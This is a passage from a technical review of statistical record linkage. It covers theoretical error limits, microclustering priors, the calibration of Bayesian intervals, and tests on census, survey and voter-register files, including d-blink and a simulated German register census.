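Suppose the line runs from 0 to 100 and *σ* is 1. With 11 entities, the gap is 10 and almost every assignment is correct. With 101 entities, the gap is 1 and 38% of assignments are correct. That share falls to 4% with 1,001 entities and 0.4% with 10,001. If each entity has one record, the expected number of correct assignments levels off at about 40, however many records the analyst adds.

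The share avoids falling to zero only if the length of the line divided by *σ* grows at least as fast as the number of entities. Johndrow and colleagues call this condition infinite separation. In practice, measurements have to become more precise as the population grows. Real analysts face a harder problem because they also have to estimate the true positions. If each person has two or three records, those estimates don't improve as the file gets larger.

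In the preprint *Theoretical Limits of Record Linkage and Microclustering* (2017), Johndrow and colleagues checked the formula by simulating 5,000 entities. Nearly all assignments were correct when the standard deviation of the errors was a tenth of the gap, but only about half were correct at two thirds of the gap and about a fifth at twice the gap. They also examined a Bayesian model that isn't given the positions, comparing a grouping that keeps two people's records apart with one that wrongly merges them. As the two people's true values get closer, the expected evidence against the merger stops growing, and as a population grows in a bounded space, it contains more and more such pairs. The posterior then has to spread over a huge number of wrong groupings.

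This result describes what happens as a population grows while the fields stay the same. It doesn't rule out accurate linkage in a particular file. A national population has a fixed size, and census records aren't points on a single line. Johndrow and colleagues show that if the number of fields grows too, entities can stay separated in a bounded space without errors having to keep shrinking. Betancourt, Zanella and Steorts (2020), in *Random Partition Models for Microclustering Tasks*, find it encouraging that logarithmic growth in the number of fields may be enough, which is consistent with the arithmetic of chance agreement, but they treat this as a suggestion that still needs support. Long web pages are much easier to tell apart than census rows because each page's hundreds of word sequences act like hundreds of fields, and two unrelated pages will almost never share most of them by chance.

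### Estimating totals instead

Johndrow and colleagues advise analysts to interpret linkage results conservatively, collect more fields, and estimate coarser quantities, such as the size of a population. They had worked on counts of deaths in the Syrian conflict, where several organizations keep overlapping lists and some victims appear on none.

They tested the last piece of advice by simulating several incomplete lists that together missed about a quarter of the population. They linked the lists by the nearest-entity rule and used the overlaps to estimate how many people were missing. As the errors grew, the share of correct links fell sharply, but the estimate's accuracy and the coverage of its 95% intervals barely changed.

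The test was easier than a real one because the linkage rule knew the position of every entity, including those on no list. Knowing the positions almost reveals the total number of entities. Suppose 300 records from one list are assigned at random to 1,000 known positions, and then 300 from another list. Each list will occupy about 259 positions, and about 67 positions will be on both. The standard two-list estimate multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap. Here, 259 × 259/67 gives about 1,000, which is the correct total even though the links are random. An analyst who has to infer the number of positions from the records doesn't have this help. The simulation shows that an estimated total can be accurate despite bad links, but it is weak evidence that totals usually are.

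### A lower bound on the error rate

Steorts, Barnes and Neiswanger (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Graphical Record Linkage*, derived a limit on recovering identities with models that treat records as distorted copies of people. The limit depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are, in this case the distributions of records that two different people would produce. If the divergence is zero, no record can help tell the two people apart.

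They first show that the divergence is never more than a number *γ*. For a single record and two people who differ on every field, *γ* is the sum over the fields of

2(1 − *β*) ln(1/(*βθ*)),

where *β* is the probability that the field is distorted and *θ* is the frequency of its rarest value. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

probability of a wrong assignment ≥ 1 − (*γ* + ln 2)/ln *r*,

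where *r* is the number of possible entities minus one. More entities raise the bound, and more distinct entities lower it.

With three fields of ten equally common values, a distortion probability of 95% and 1,001 entities, *γ* is about 0.7, and at least 80% of assignments must be wrong. With realistic data, such as five of these fields and 5% distortion, *γ* is about 50, and the lower bound on the error rate stays below zero until there are about 10²² entities. Counting combinations is a more useful check for census files, because five fields with ten values each have only 100,000 combinations and can't distinguish more people than that even without errors.

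The bound holds for a wide class of priors on the links, because it depends on how people's true values turn into records. The simulations by Steorts and colleagues are more informative about practice. With up to 500 synthetic records, error rates rose with the number of records and the amount of distortion, and fell with more fields per record or more possible values per field. A realistic sampler did almost as well as one that drew directly from the correct distribution, so most of the errors came from the data, not the algorithm. As a rough guide, Steorts and colleagues expect linkage to be easier when distortion is below about 4% and there are at least five fields.

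### Priors for many small clusters

A prior can't add information that the fields lack, but a bad one can pull the estimated total away from the truth. Most standard clustering models are bad priors for linking people's records because they assume that each cluster grows with the dataset. That assumption suits tasks such as sorting patients into a few subtypes of a disease, but the number of census records per person doesn't grow with the population.

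Jeffrey Miller and colleagues named the alternative in *Microclustering* (2015). A model has the microclustering property if its largest cluster's share of the records tends to zero as the file grows. An ordinary mixture model can't have this property because it gives each cluster a fixed probability of receiving the next record. By the law of large numbers, the cluster's share of the file approaches that probability. A cluster with a probability of 0.001 will have about 1,000 records in a file of a million and 80,000 in a file of 80 million.

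In *Flexible Models for Microclustering with Application to Entity Resolution*, Zanella, Betancourt and colleagues (2016) explain that a useful model has to give up one of two convenient features to avoid this. One is that the order of the records doesn't matter. The other, called projectivity, is that the model for a whole file implies the same model for part of it. Since the order of census records is usually arbitrary, they gave up projectivity. This makes it harder for auditors to analyze a sample of records and extrapolate to the full collection. Betancourt, Zanella and Steorts point out that extrapolation still makes sense if the sample consists of whole clusters, but an auditor who doesn't yet know the clusters can't easily draw such a sample.

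Small clusters alone don't make a prior suitable for counting. The earlier prior, in which each record points to a person at random, also produces small clusters, but it allows only a narrow range of totals.

Betancourt, Sosa and Rodríguez (2020), in *A Prior for Record Linkage Based on Allelic Partitions*, give the analyst direct control over the total number of clusters. An allelic partition lists how many clusters there are of each size, such as 8,000 people with one record and 1,000 with two. The analyst sets a maximum cluster size, then a prior for the number of clusters of each size, starting with the largest. When three surveys each interview a person at most once, the maximum is three. The original microclustering property would allow the largest cluster to keep growing slowly with the file, but the fixed maximum prevents this.

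Suppose the file has 10,000 records and nobody has more than two, so it can contain at most 5,000 pairs. An analyst who expects 20% of those pairs to exist, or 1,000, give or take 250, has a prior for the number of people centered on 9,000 with a standard deviation of about 250. The random-pointer prior has a standard deviation of only 31.

Betancourt and colleagues tested this prior and two older microclustering priors on three sets of records with known identities. Every posterior overestimated the number of people. Under one standard loss function, the best single groupings contained 2,057 to 2,063 people for 2,000 voters in Durham County, North Carolina, and 1,053 to 1,072 for 1,000 participants in a US income survey. The totals were too high even when the researchers centered the new prior on the true cluster sizes. The overestimates therefore probably came from the model of errors or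 from the fields, which for the voters included only initials instead of names.

The newest of these priors is much faster to compute. In *Large-scale entity resolution via microclustering Ewens-Pitman random partitions*, Beraha and Favaro (2025) start from a standard prior in which records arrive one at a time. In its simplest form, the *i*th record starts a new cluster with probability *θ*/(*θ* + *i* − 1) and otherwise joins an existing one, and it is more likely to join a larger one. If *θ* is 1, 10,000 records form only about ten clusters. Beraha and Favaro instead set *θ* to a constant *λ* times the number of records and prove that this gives the microclustering property. Contardi, Dolera and Favaro showed in 2024 that the number of clusters divided by the number of records then approaches *λ* ln((*λ* + 1)/*λ*). With *λ* at 4.35, 10,000 records are expected to represent about 9,000 people.

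If the analyst fixes *λ*, however, the standard deviation of that total is only about 30, so the prior constrains the total as tightly as the random pointers do. An analyst who is unsure of the total also has to put a distribution on *λ*, which the method allows.

The speed comes from variational inference, which replaces sampling with a search for the closest distribution of a simpler kind. On 2,000 synthetic records it took 5 to 10 seconds, compared with 10 to 12 minutes for a sampler. It was almost as accurate as the sampler when 1% of values were distorted and slightly less so at 5%. Beraha and Favaro measured how well the groupings matched the truth but not whether intervals contained the true values. They may not, because the simpler distribution treats each record's assignment as independent of the others, which can make intervals for totals too narrow.

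### What calibration guarantees

Bayesian 95% intervals contain the true value in 95% of files, on average, if the true identities and error rates are drawn from the analyst's prior, the records are generated by the linkage model, and the analyst calculates the posterior exactly.

The proof takes one line. Write *x* for a possible file and *C*(*x*) for the interval the analyst would report after seeing it. Then

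P(truth in *C*) = Σ P(*x*) × P(truth in *C*(*x*) | *x*) = Σ P(*x*) × 0.95 = 0.95.

The middle step holds because the posterior is the actual distribution of the truth among all the occasions that produce the file *x*.

The proof does not require the links to be accurate. For the 50 John Smiths, a correct posterior gives each possible pairing a probability of 2%, and 2% of those pairings are right, so the probabilities are perfectly calibrated but almost useless for identifying anyone. The number of people is still certain because both lists are complete.

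A Bayesian credible interval's coverage is guaranteed only on average over the prior, so it can fail for a particular kind of file. Suppose 95% of files have about 10% duplicates, the other 5% have about 30%, and the records carry no information about which kind a file is. An interval around 10% is then a correct 95% interval, but it misses the true rate in every heavily duplicated file. An auditor who checks only suspicious collections could see it fail almost every time.

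If the model is wrong, the calculated posterior no longer matches the distribution of the truth given the file, so the middle step of the proof fails. More data doesn't fix this, because the posterior usually narrows around the version of the model that best fits the data, which may imply the wrong total.

A linkage model that treats fields as independent can greatly underestimate how many pairs of records agree by chance. Suppose 20,000 pairs in a file of a million records agree on names, sex and full date of birth. The model predicts that about 170 of them are coincidences, with a standard deviation of about 13, so its 95% interval for the number of true matches is roughly 19,800 to 19,860. But first names go in and out of fashion, so people of the same age are more likely to share one. If this makes coincidences five times as common, about 850 pairs are coincidences and only 19,150 are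 true matches. The model's estimate is then about 50 standard deviations too high, even though it uses the correct agreement rate for each field on its own.

In a file of 80 million records, the same mistake leaves about 4.4 million coincidences uncounted and puts the estimate off by about 4,000 standard deviations. In a file of 10,000 records, the expected number of coincidences is below one under either assumption, so a test on a file that size would not reveal the problem.

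## Tests on records whose true identities are known

An analyst can test a method's intervals on files where it is already known which records belong to the same person. Some of these files are surveys or voter rolls with identity numbers, which the analyst leaves out when running the method. Others describe artificial people. Precision and recall measure only the accuracy of the links. A fair test of the intervals requires many files.

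### Five files linked with d-blink

Marchant and colleagues tested d-blink on five files in which the records' true identities are known. The two synthetic files are an imitation employment census with two extra surveys, and a standard test file of 10,000 records in which 1,000 people appear twice. The three real files are two snapshots of North Carolina's voter roll, three waves of the National Long-Term Care Survey of elderly Americans, and two waves of the Bank of Italy's household survey. The voter file includes only people whose details changed between the snapshots. The identity numbers in the voter file and the Italian survey may contain some errors.

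| File | Records | True number of people | Error in estimated number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment census (synthetic) | 660,000 | 400,000 | +1.7% | 97.6% | 85.3% |
| North Carolina voters | 448,134 | 296,433 | −3.6% | 91.5% | 96.5% |
| Long-Term Care Survey | 57,077 | 34,945 | −22.1% | 83.2% | 91.0% |
| Italian household survey | 39,743 | 28,584 | −37.7% | 25.1% | 54.0% |
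| Standard test file (synthetic) | 10,000 | 9,000 | −11.0% | 63.3% | 99.7% |

Precision and recall are poor guides to the error in the estimated number of people. On the Long-Term Care Survey, d-blink found 91% of the true matches and 83% of its links were correct, but its estimate of the number of people was 22% too low. Marchant and colleagues also tried linking only records that agree on every field, which gave almost the same recall, a precision of 90%, and a count 2% too high. On the standard test file, this rule found 8 of the 1,000 matching pairs and counted 9,992 people. d-blink found 997 of the pairs, but its estimate of about 8,010 people was too low by about as much as the rule's count was too high. d-blink's counts were much more accurate than the rule's on the employment census and the voter file, where the rule's counts were 10% and 51% too high.

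The precision and recall describe a single linkage extracted from the posterior, while the estimated number of people evidently comes from the posterior draws. On the standard test file, the extracted linkage has about 1,574 links, so the 10,000 records form at least 8,426 groups. An auditor who counted each group as one person would therefore get a different answer from one who used the draws.

In an appendix, Marchant and colleagues report that the posteriors for the number of people were narrow and mostly too low. In their plots, the draws for the standard test file stayed between roughly 7,950 and 8,100 people. For the employment census, which had the smallest error, they stayed between about 406,000 and 407,500. The true number was 400,000. For all five files, the true number lies well outside the plotted range. If 95% intervals were calibrated and the files were independent, the probability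 that all five would miss the true number would be about three in ten million.

### How the prior lowers the total

One cause is the prior on the links, which d-blink inherited from blink. This prior links each record at random to one of *n* possible people, where *n* is also the number of records. For 10,000 records, the expected number of people under this prior is about 6,321, with a standard deviation of only about 31, the square root of *n*(1/*e* − 2/*e*²). The standard test file has 9,000 people.

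The effect on a single link is also large. Suppose the sampler has correctly grouped the records in the standard test file and is about to redraw one record's link. About 9,000 of the 10,000 possible people already have another record linked to them. Before the sampler considers any names or dates, the record therefore has a 90% probability of sharing a person with another record. Only 2,000 of the 10,000 records (20%) actually do. The prior odds are 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 4, which is 36 times too high. A doubtful pair that should have a 9% probability of matching (odds of 1 to 10) instead has a 78% probability (odds of 3.6 to 1).

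This prior is always centered on 63% of the number of records. The true number of people was 61% of the number of records in the employment census and 66% in the voter file, so the prior was already close to the right total. d-blink's small errors on those two files are therefore weaker evidence for the method than they appear.

The prior can't explain the two largest errors, though. On the Long-Term Care Survey, the prior mean was 3% above the true number, and the posterior was 22% below it. On the Italian survey, the prior mean was 12% too low and the posterior was 38% too low. In both cases the data moved the estimate farther from the truth, which points to a fault in how the model accounts for differences between records.

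### Sensitivity to the assumed error rate

Marchant and colleagues found that d-blink tends to overestimate distortion, the rate of errors in the data. This makes the model treat a disagreement between two records as weaker evidence against a match, so it links too many records. On the standard test file, they varied the strength of the prior on distortion while keeping its mean at about 1%. The strength of a beta prior is the sum of its two parameters, and it works roughly like the number of values already checked for errors.

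| Strength of the prior | Error in estimated number of people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −17.5% | 53% | 99.9% |
| 101 | −16.6% | 54% | 99.9% |
| 1,010 (default) | −11.0% | 63% | 99.7% |
| 10,100 | −1.6% | 92% | 98.5% |

The file has 10,000 values for each field, so the strongest prior has about as much influence as the data. This prior gives a good answer because it largely prevents high estimates of the error rate. An analyst who didn't know the true identities would need other evidence, such as a hand-checked sample, to justify that much confidence in a 1% error rate.

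The estimate rose by more than 1,400 people, from about 7,430 under the weakest prior to about 8,860 under the strongest, while the draws under the default prior varied by only about 150. An interval from any one of these runs leaves out most of the uncertainty, because it treats the choice of prior as settled.

The estimate also depended on how many possible people the records could point to. Marchant and colleagues tried 9,000, 10,000 and 11,000. The true number of people in the file is 9,000, but that setting gave the worst estimate, 15.7% too low, compared with 7.4% too low for 11,000. Random pointing leaves some possible people without a record, so setting the number of possible people to the true count gives a prior that is too low for the number of people observed in the file.

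They also changed how strongly the model favors similar spellings when a name is distorted. Halving that preference raised precision from 63% to 69% but doubled the error in the total, leaving it 22.1% too low. Making the preference five times as strong cut precision to 21% and recall to 39%, yet the total was only 12.5% too low. An auditor who tuned d-blink for accurate links could therefore make its count less accurate.

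### Revised priors and a new model of errors

*Bayesian Graphical Entity Resolution using Exchangeable Random Partition Priors* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Steorts, 2023) revises both parts of the model. In blink and d-blink, a value marked as distorted can still equal the true value. This matters most for names, because the model favors distorted values spelled like the true one, and an exact match is the most similar spelling. The sampler can therefore mark almost every name as distorted with little loss of probability, and differences between names then lose most of their weight. On the standard test file, blink's estimated distortion rate for names was almost 100%. In the revised model, a distorted value must differ from the true one, and names that resemble no other name are less likely to be distorted.

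The new priors also let the data influence the estimated number of people. In one version, the sampler estimates the number of possible people along with the links. On simulated files with few duplicates, this estimate was about eight times the number of records. If 10,000 records are assigned at random to 80,000 possible people, about 9,400 people have at least one record. That is close to the roughly 9,500 people in such a file, and far above the 6,321 expected under the old prior. The other two versions allow for an unlimited population. All three were about equally accurate on files of up to 10,000 records.

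On the standard test file, the two revisions together raised precision from 34% to 92% and lowered recall from 99% to 97%. The old prior did as well as the new ones on the Alabama records from the Long-Term Care Survey, but Marchant and colleagues point out that this may be a coincidence. The old prior's expected number of people for those 5,359 records is 3,387, close to the true number of 3,307.

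The 2023 study gives 95% credible intervals for precision and recall, which describe how much the accuracy varies from one draw to another. These intervals can be narrow because every draw contains the same mistakes. The study's comparison included Sadinle's 2014 method for finding duplicates within a file, which sets a lower limit on the probability that matching records agree. Without that limit, the method's draws on the standard test file contained about 13,000 matching pairs instead of 1,000, and its precision was 6.8%, with an interval of only 6.7% to 6.8%.

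Marchant and colleagues also plot the error in the number of people for each of their four labelled files, but they don't report how often the intervals contain the true number. Their precision and recall figures allow a rough check on the number of matching pairs, because recall divided by precision equals the estimated number of pairs divided by the true number. With the version that estimates the number of possible people, at most 2.5% of the draws for the standard test file had a precision above 92.0%, and at most 2.5% had a recall below 95.5%. At least 95% of the draws therefore linked more than 1,038 pairs, when the true number was 1,000.

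By the same calculation, at least 95% of the draws for a file of computer science citations had less than 71% of the true number of pairs. For a file of restaurant listings, the draws varied enough that the true number could be within their range. The revised model is much more accurate than blink, but on at least two of the four files its posterior for the number of pairs was almost entirely on one side of the true number.

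Marchant and colleagues then simulated 16 files that deliberately broke the model's assumptions. Members of a household shared an address and often a surname, so errors and coincidences were no longer independent across people and fields. The new model's accuracy changed little with the amount of duplication, although its recall fell by about 10 percentage points when errors were common. Blink performed well when many people had several records, but it linked far too many records when over 95% of people had only one. An audit of an already cleaned collection would resemble that last case. Marchant and colleagues again reported precision and recall, but no coverage rate.

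### Details that change truthfully

Someone who finishes a degree between two surveys gives two different answers, and both are correct. Earlier models allow each person only one true value per field, so they treat one of the answers as an error. *A Comprehensive Bayesian Approach to Entity Resolution for Data with Multiple Truths* (Kim, Kaplan and Koslovsky, 2026) relaxes this restriction in a model called CHOMPER. The model treats neighboring education levels as compatible with the true one. For income and house prices, the recorded value follows a normal distribution around the person's true value, with a width chosen by the analyst.

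Kim and colleagues tested the model on the 2020 and 2022 waves of the Italian household survey, in which 10,255 of 28,000 people took part both times. They linked the records separately in each of Italy's 20 regions and compared three approaches:

- With four fields that don't change, such as sex and place of birth, recall was 23% and precision 9%.
- With education, income and house price added as if they never changed, the model found almost none of the matches.
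- With the same seven fields and allowance for change, recall was 30% and precision 19%.

Allowing for change made the extra fields useful, but about four in five links were still false. The estimated number of people was generally closer to the truth than under the other approaches, though it was too high in two of the four regions in Kim and colleagues' main results.

They also generated 30 synthetic datasets for each of several degrees of overlap between two files. When 30% of the 750 people appeared in both files, allowing for change raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.27 to 0.58. The main results again include accuracy but not how often intervals contained the true number of people. Thirty datasets would be enough to detect serious overconfidence, since 95% intervals that contained the true number only 60% of the time would miss it in about twelve datasets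 instead of one or two.

CHOMPER still uses the prior in which records point to people at random. In the simulation with 30% overlap, the two files have about 975 records in total, so the prior mean for the number of people is 616, with a standard deviation of about 10, while the true number is 750. Kim and colleagues suggest that analysts could use a microclustering prior instead. They also offer a faster version based on variational inference but warn that it understates uncertainty, so it is less suitable for an interval.

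### A simulated census of 80 million people

Germany's 2011 and 2022 censuses combined administrative registers with sample surveys of the population. For 2031, Germany plans to drop those surveys and rely on registers for everything except the census of buildings. To check whether people in the population registers still live in the country, officials will search ten other registers for recent signs of them. If they miss a link between two records of the same person, they may overlook evidence that the person still lives there. Germany is adding a common identity number to its registers, but some may not have it in time. Officials would then have to link records by name, date of birth and similar details.

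In *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, Schnell and Weiand (2026) tested this plan on 80,206,770 synthetic people. They reproduced features that make real populations hard to link, such as surnames shared within families, twins, and the way first names vary with age. They then created a population register and a second register for each of 1,458 scenarios. The scenarios differ in the fields available, the error rate, the share of people in the second register, the share of records with an identity number, outdated addresses, duplicates, and how often staff update the records. The error rates come from a two-year study of young people in Hamburg, multiplied by 4, 8 or 16 to represent errors that accumulate over longer periods.

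They linked the records with Splink, a program based on the Fellegi–Sunter model, with settings chosen to avoid false links. In scenarios without identity numbers or duplicates, average precision was above 99.9% at every error level. Average recall ranged from 90.8% to 99.3%, depending on the fields and the error rate. The table's counts of missed links are for the middle error rate and a second register covering half the population. Under the best conditions, 90% of records have an identity number, all records are up to date, and there are no duplicates. Under the worst, no record has an identity number, staff never update the records, and 1% are duplicates.

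| Fields available | Average recall, lowest to highest error rate | Missed links, best conditions | Missed links, worst conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, date of birth and sex | 96.2% to 90.8% | 450,630 | 3,515,691 |
| The same, with place of birth | 99.1% to 96.8% | 162,268 | 1,397,614 |
| All available fields | 99.3% to 97.3% | 120,945 | 1,212,247 |

Across all error rates, missed links ranged from about 53,000 to 732,000 under the best conditions and from 961,000 to 4.9 million under the worst. Schnell and Weiand consider 500,000 to a million missed links per register plausible in some scenarios. Reviewing 450,000 cases for a single register at 15 minutes each would take clerks more than 112,500 hours, or about a year's work for 66 people.

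False links were much rarer than missed ones. With only names, date of birth and sex, the best conditions in the table produced 1,310 false links and 450,630 missed ones. Because the false links offset so few of the missed ones, the number of links understates the number of people who appear in both registers.

The missed links were also concentrated among people with poor records. When all fields were available, giving 90% of records an identity number reduced missed links by only about 77%. Schnell and Weiand assumed that records with errors are less likely to receive a number, because officials assign the numbers by linking records themselves.

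Real registers could be harder to link than the simulated ones, because the simulation used names that were already standardized and assumed that everyone in the second register was also part of the true population. However, the error rates are extrapolated from one study of young people, because the authorities have published little about the quality of the registers.

The simulation measures how many errors Fellegi–Sunter linkage makes, but it doesn't produce posterior intervals for the number of matches. A similar design could test such intervals. If a Bayesian method gave a calibrated 95% interval in each of the 1,458 scenarios, about 1,385 of the intervals should contain the true number. That test would be difficult to run at full scale with the models Marchant and colleagues developed. They say their 2023 model can handle around 10,000 records, and the largest file they linked with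 d-blink had about a million.

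## Applications to census data

Marchant and colleagues used d-blink to link a million-record census file from the state of Wyoming. As with most real census files, nobody knows the true identity behind every record, so researchers have to check their links against a labelled subset, clerks' decisions or a separate count.

### Counting people in Wyoming

Marchant and colleagues combined 494,000 records from the 2010 US census with 556,000 from the Numident, a file the Social Security Administration builds from applications for Social Security numbers. To find out how many people the 1,050,000 records describe, they ran d-blink on first name, last name, date of birth, sex and zip code.

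The posterior mean was 616,000 people with a standard error of 5,000, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 606,000 to 626,000. An earlier unadjusted count for the state was 563,626, about ten standard errors lower. Precision was 97% and recall was 84% on a limited subset of the records, where identifiers show which ones belong to the same person.

Marchant and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap:

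- Some people may have a Social Security record but no census record.
- The model may have counted some people twice because their records were too poor to link.
- The census data may differ slightly from the data behind the earlier count, for example in the treatment of blank forms.

The first and third reasons would produce a gap even if every link were correct. The posterior estimates how many people have a record in either file, whereas the earlier count covers people in the census. The gap alone therefore can't show that the interval is miscalibrated. The second reason would be a real error, and a recall of 84% makes it plausible.

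We can't determine the size of that error from the labelled subset. If nobody appears twice in the same file, 616,000 people implies 434,000 links between the files. With 97% precision and 84% recall, there would be 434,000 × 0.97/0.84, or about 501,000, true links, which is more than the number of census records. Either many people appear twice within a file, or the accuracy on the labelled records doesn't hold exactly for the rest. Marchant and colleagues warn that the labelled records may not be representative.

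The prior may also have pushed the estimate up. It assigns records to people at random, which for a file of this size gives about 664,000 different people, with a standard deviation of only about 320. Readers can't check whether the sampler had converged, because confidentiality rules kept Marchant and colleagues from publishing its diagnostics. They report only that the diagnostics were consistent with those for their other files.

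### Estimating how many people a census missed

To estimate how many people a census missed, an agency can survey some areas again and link the survey to the census. Suppose a town has 100,000 residents, of whom the census counts 95,000. A survey then reaches 10,000 residents at random, and 9,500 of them are matched to a census record. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of matches gives 95,000 × 10,000/9,500, or 100,000 people.

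If the linkage misses 1% of those matches, it finds 9,405, and the estimated population rises to 101,010. This is only 1% too high, but the estimated number of people the census missed rises from 5,000 to 6,010, which is 20% too high. False links lower both estimates. This is why ONS set such a high recall target for the 2021 census.

*A hierarchical Bayesian approach to record linkage and population size problems* (Tancredi and Liseo, 2010) tests its method on 34 records from Italy's 2001 census and 45 from a follow-up survey of the same small area. Each record has only the first two consonants of the surname, the person's sex and one of 17 levels of education. With 30 matches, the standard formula estimates a population of 51, which means the census missed 17 people, but with 24 matches it estimates 64, which means the census missed 30.

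In *Practical Bayesian Inference for Record Linkage*, McVeigh and Murray (2017) reanalysed these records with a model that penalizes each additional link. As they varied the penalty, their population estimates ranged from 51 to 64, and their 95% intervals together covered 49 to 78. Tancredi and Liseo had used a single prior and reported a median of 57, with an interval of 49 to 72. Three pairs of records account for the main differences between the two analyses. The records in each pair agree on surname consonants and sex but not on education, and the pairs' match probabilities fall sharply as the penalty increases.

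The true matches in this area are unknown, so neither interval can be checked against them. But the interval from a single prior leaves out part of the uncertainty, as it did with d-blink on the standard test file.

The same data show that a pairwise method can fail badly when fields contain little identifying information. McVeigh and Murray estimated Fellegi–Sunter weights with the EM algorithm, ignoring the rule that each record has at most one partner. Agreement on education alone then counted as evidence for a match, even when surname and sex both differed. Pairs with the same surname consonants and sex but different education got a strongly negative weight.

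### Checking match probabilities at the Census Bureau

The US Census Bureau tried Bayesian matching on a much larger coverage survey. After the 2010 census, it interviewed people at about 170,000 housing units and linked them to their census records by computer and clerical review. In *Bayesian Record Linkage Models for Census Coverage Measurement Matching*, Mule and Imel used the households that gave the same phone number in both sources. These contained about 488,000 survey records and 492,000 census records, and comparing people within linked households produced over 760,000 pairs.

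Their model estimated 199,112 matches, 2% fewer than the 203,196 that the Bureau's existing computer matching had found. In a coverage survey, 2% fewer matches would raise the estimated population by about 2%.

Mule and Imel also broke the results down by pattern of field agreement, which allows a direct check on calibration. In 1,167 pairs, the names and sex agreed, the month of birth differed, and the middle initial, day of birth and age were missing. The model gave these pairs an average match probability of 23%, which implies about 268 matches. After clerical review, 1,030 (88%) of the survey records with this pattern were confirmed matches.

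The probability was so low because the model evaluated each pair separately. Mule and Imel found that these pairs were in households where other people matched with high probability. If the rest of a family matches, two records with the same name and sex probably describe the same person, even if one record has the wrong month of birth. The clerks may have been more likely to confirm the Bureau's links because its computer matching came first, but this is unlikely to explain a difference between 23% and 88%.

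The model's match probabilities were too high for some other pairs. In 1,050 pairs, the first name and middle initial differed but the surname, sex, age, and day and month of birth agreed. Their average match probability was 97%, but 968 of them (92%) were matches in the final results.

A close total is weak evidence that the match probabilities behind it are correct, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The two methods differed by more than 100 matches on 17 patterns. Ignoring direction, these differences add up to 3,734 matches, but the net difference is 1,404. Mule and Imel then let the match probabilities vary between households, using simpler comparisons and leaving out households with only one pair. The totals came within 0.3% of each other, but 26 patterns now differed by more than 100 matches.

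### Restricting the search in California's voter registers

*Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (McVeigh, Spahn and Murray, 2020) links the 1932 and 1936 voter registers of Alameda County, California, to study how many people changed party during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. The registers contain 259,162 and 288,087 records, which form about 75 billion pairs, far too many for a sampler to process. A computer had read the registers from scanned pages, so names, addresses and occupations contained errors.

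They narrowed the search in two stages. First, they kept only pairs that agreed on the first three letters of the first name or surname, which left about 850 million pairs. Then they calculated a rough weight for each pair and discarded the clear non-matches. The remaining pairs connected the records into 94,997 small blocks, with about 820,000 pairs in total. The sampler took 3.7 hours on one workstation, and the whole job took less than 7.5 hours.

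Restricting the sampler to blocks saves time but sets the match probability of every pair outside them to exactly zero. On the small Italian files, where the full sampler could also run, the restricted version was ten times as fast and gave similar results, but it excluded a few pairs to which the full sampler gave match probabilities of up to 12%. In a larger test on synthetic data, McVeigh and Murray found that the blocks contained 24,877 of 25,000 true matches.

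Blocking can also distort the estimated error rates, with much larger effects. The first stage keeps pairs of strangers who happen to have similar names. If the model learns only from these pairs, it overestimates how often strangers' names agree and gives a shared name too little weight. McVeigh and colleagues corrected this by counting the excluded pairs as non-matches when estimating chance agreement. The posterior mean was about 137,600 links with the correction and 87,200, or 37% lower, without it. An analyst who left out the correction would have reported an interval around the lower total, with no sign of the error.

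To check the links, McVeigh and colleagues sampled 800 pairs that their model or fastLink, a widely available Fellegi–Sunter program, had classified as matches. A reviewer judged each pair without knowing which method had linked it.

| | Bayesian model | fastLink |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum match probability for a link | 50% | 90% |
| False links, leaving out undecided pairs | 11% | 27% |
| False links, counting undecided pairs as false | 14% | 29% |

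If fastLink's probabilities were calibrated, at most 10% of links with a probability of 90% or more would be false. The actual share was at least 27%, so the program was seriously overconfident on these files. The Bayesian figures are consistent with calibration but don't establish it, because a link with a probability just above 50% should be wrong almost half the time. A proper test would compare the reviewer's verdicts with the average stated probability.

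### Links between historical censuses

Social scientists also link censuses taken decades apart to follow people through their lives. Alexander and Genadek, in *Using administrative records to support the linkage of census data*, describe a project to link US censuses from 1960 to 1990 with each other and with earlier and later ones. Most links go through tax and Social Security records, which contain information that a census lacks, such as former names and past addresses. They summarize the results of earlier work:

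| Census | Share of records linked to administrative records | Links estimated to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 40% of adults, 70% of children | about 4% |
| 1960 (pilot of 1,500 records) | about 75% | not reported |
| 1990 (pilot of 28,000 records) | 84% | not reported |
| 2000 | about 90% | under 1% |

Direct links between successive censuses from 1850 to 1940 usually cover 10 to 45% of native-born men, and a much smaller share of the whole population. The low rates are partly unavoidable, since people die, emigrate or change their names.

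The error rates in the table cover only false links. Alexander and Genadek know of no preliminary study that estimates how many of the unlinked people should have been linked, though they plan to measure this in the new data. A researcher following individuals can accept missed links if the linked people are representative, but counting how many people appear in both censuses requires an estimate of how many links were missed.

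The linked people aren't fully representative either. In recent censuses, they include too many citizens, people who haven't migrated and people who speak English well, because these groups are more likely to appear in federal records. Link rates are lowest in the Southwest and highest in the upper Midwest.

### How often intervals are right after linkage

Uncertainty about links matters most when researchers use the linked data to answer another question. Hu and Reiter measured its effect in the regression simulations described earlier. They varied how many of the four fields in each record contained errors and whether half or all of the records had a match. The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true slope when the predictor explained 90% of the variation in the outcome.

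| Records with a match | Fields with errors | Posterior linkages used directly | Corrected for false links | True links only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 of 4 | 86% | 90% | 90% |
| All | 3 of 4 | 82% | 90% | 91% |
| Half | 1 of 4 | 77% | 91% | 89% |
| Half | 3 of 4 | 40% | 93% | 93% |

Overlap between the files affected linkage accuracy more than errors in the fields did. When every record has a match, the model can always compare the correct record with the false candidates. But when only half do, it can link a person who is missing from the other file to someone else's record.

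The intervals did far worse when people with and without a match had different values of the predictor. With a weaker relationship and only one field in error, intervals computed directly from the linkages contained the true slope about 3% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it only 81 to 84% of the time, because the correction assumes that the predictor is unrelated to whether a link is correct. This assumption often fails for census data. People who move house, for example, are harder to link and may also differ in income or age.

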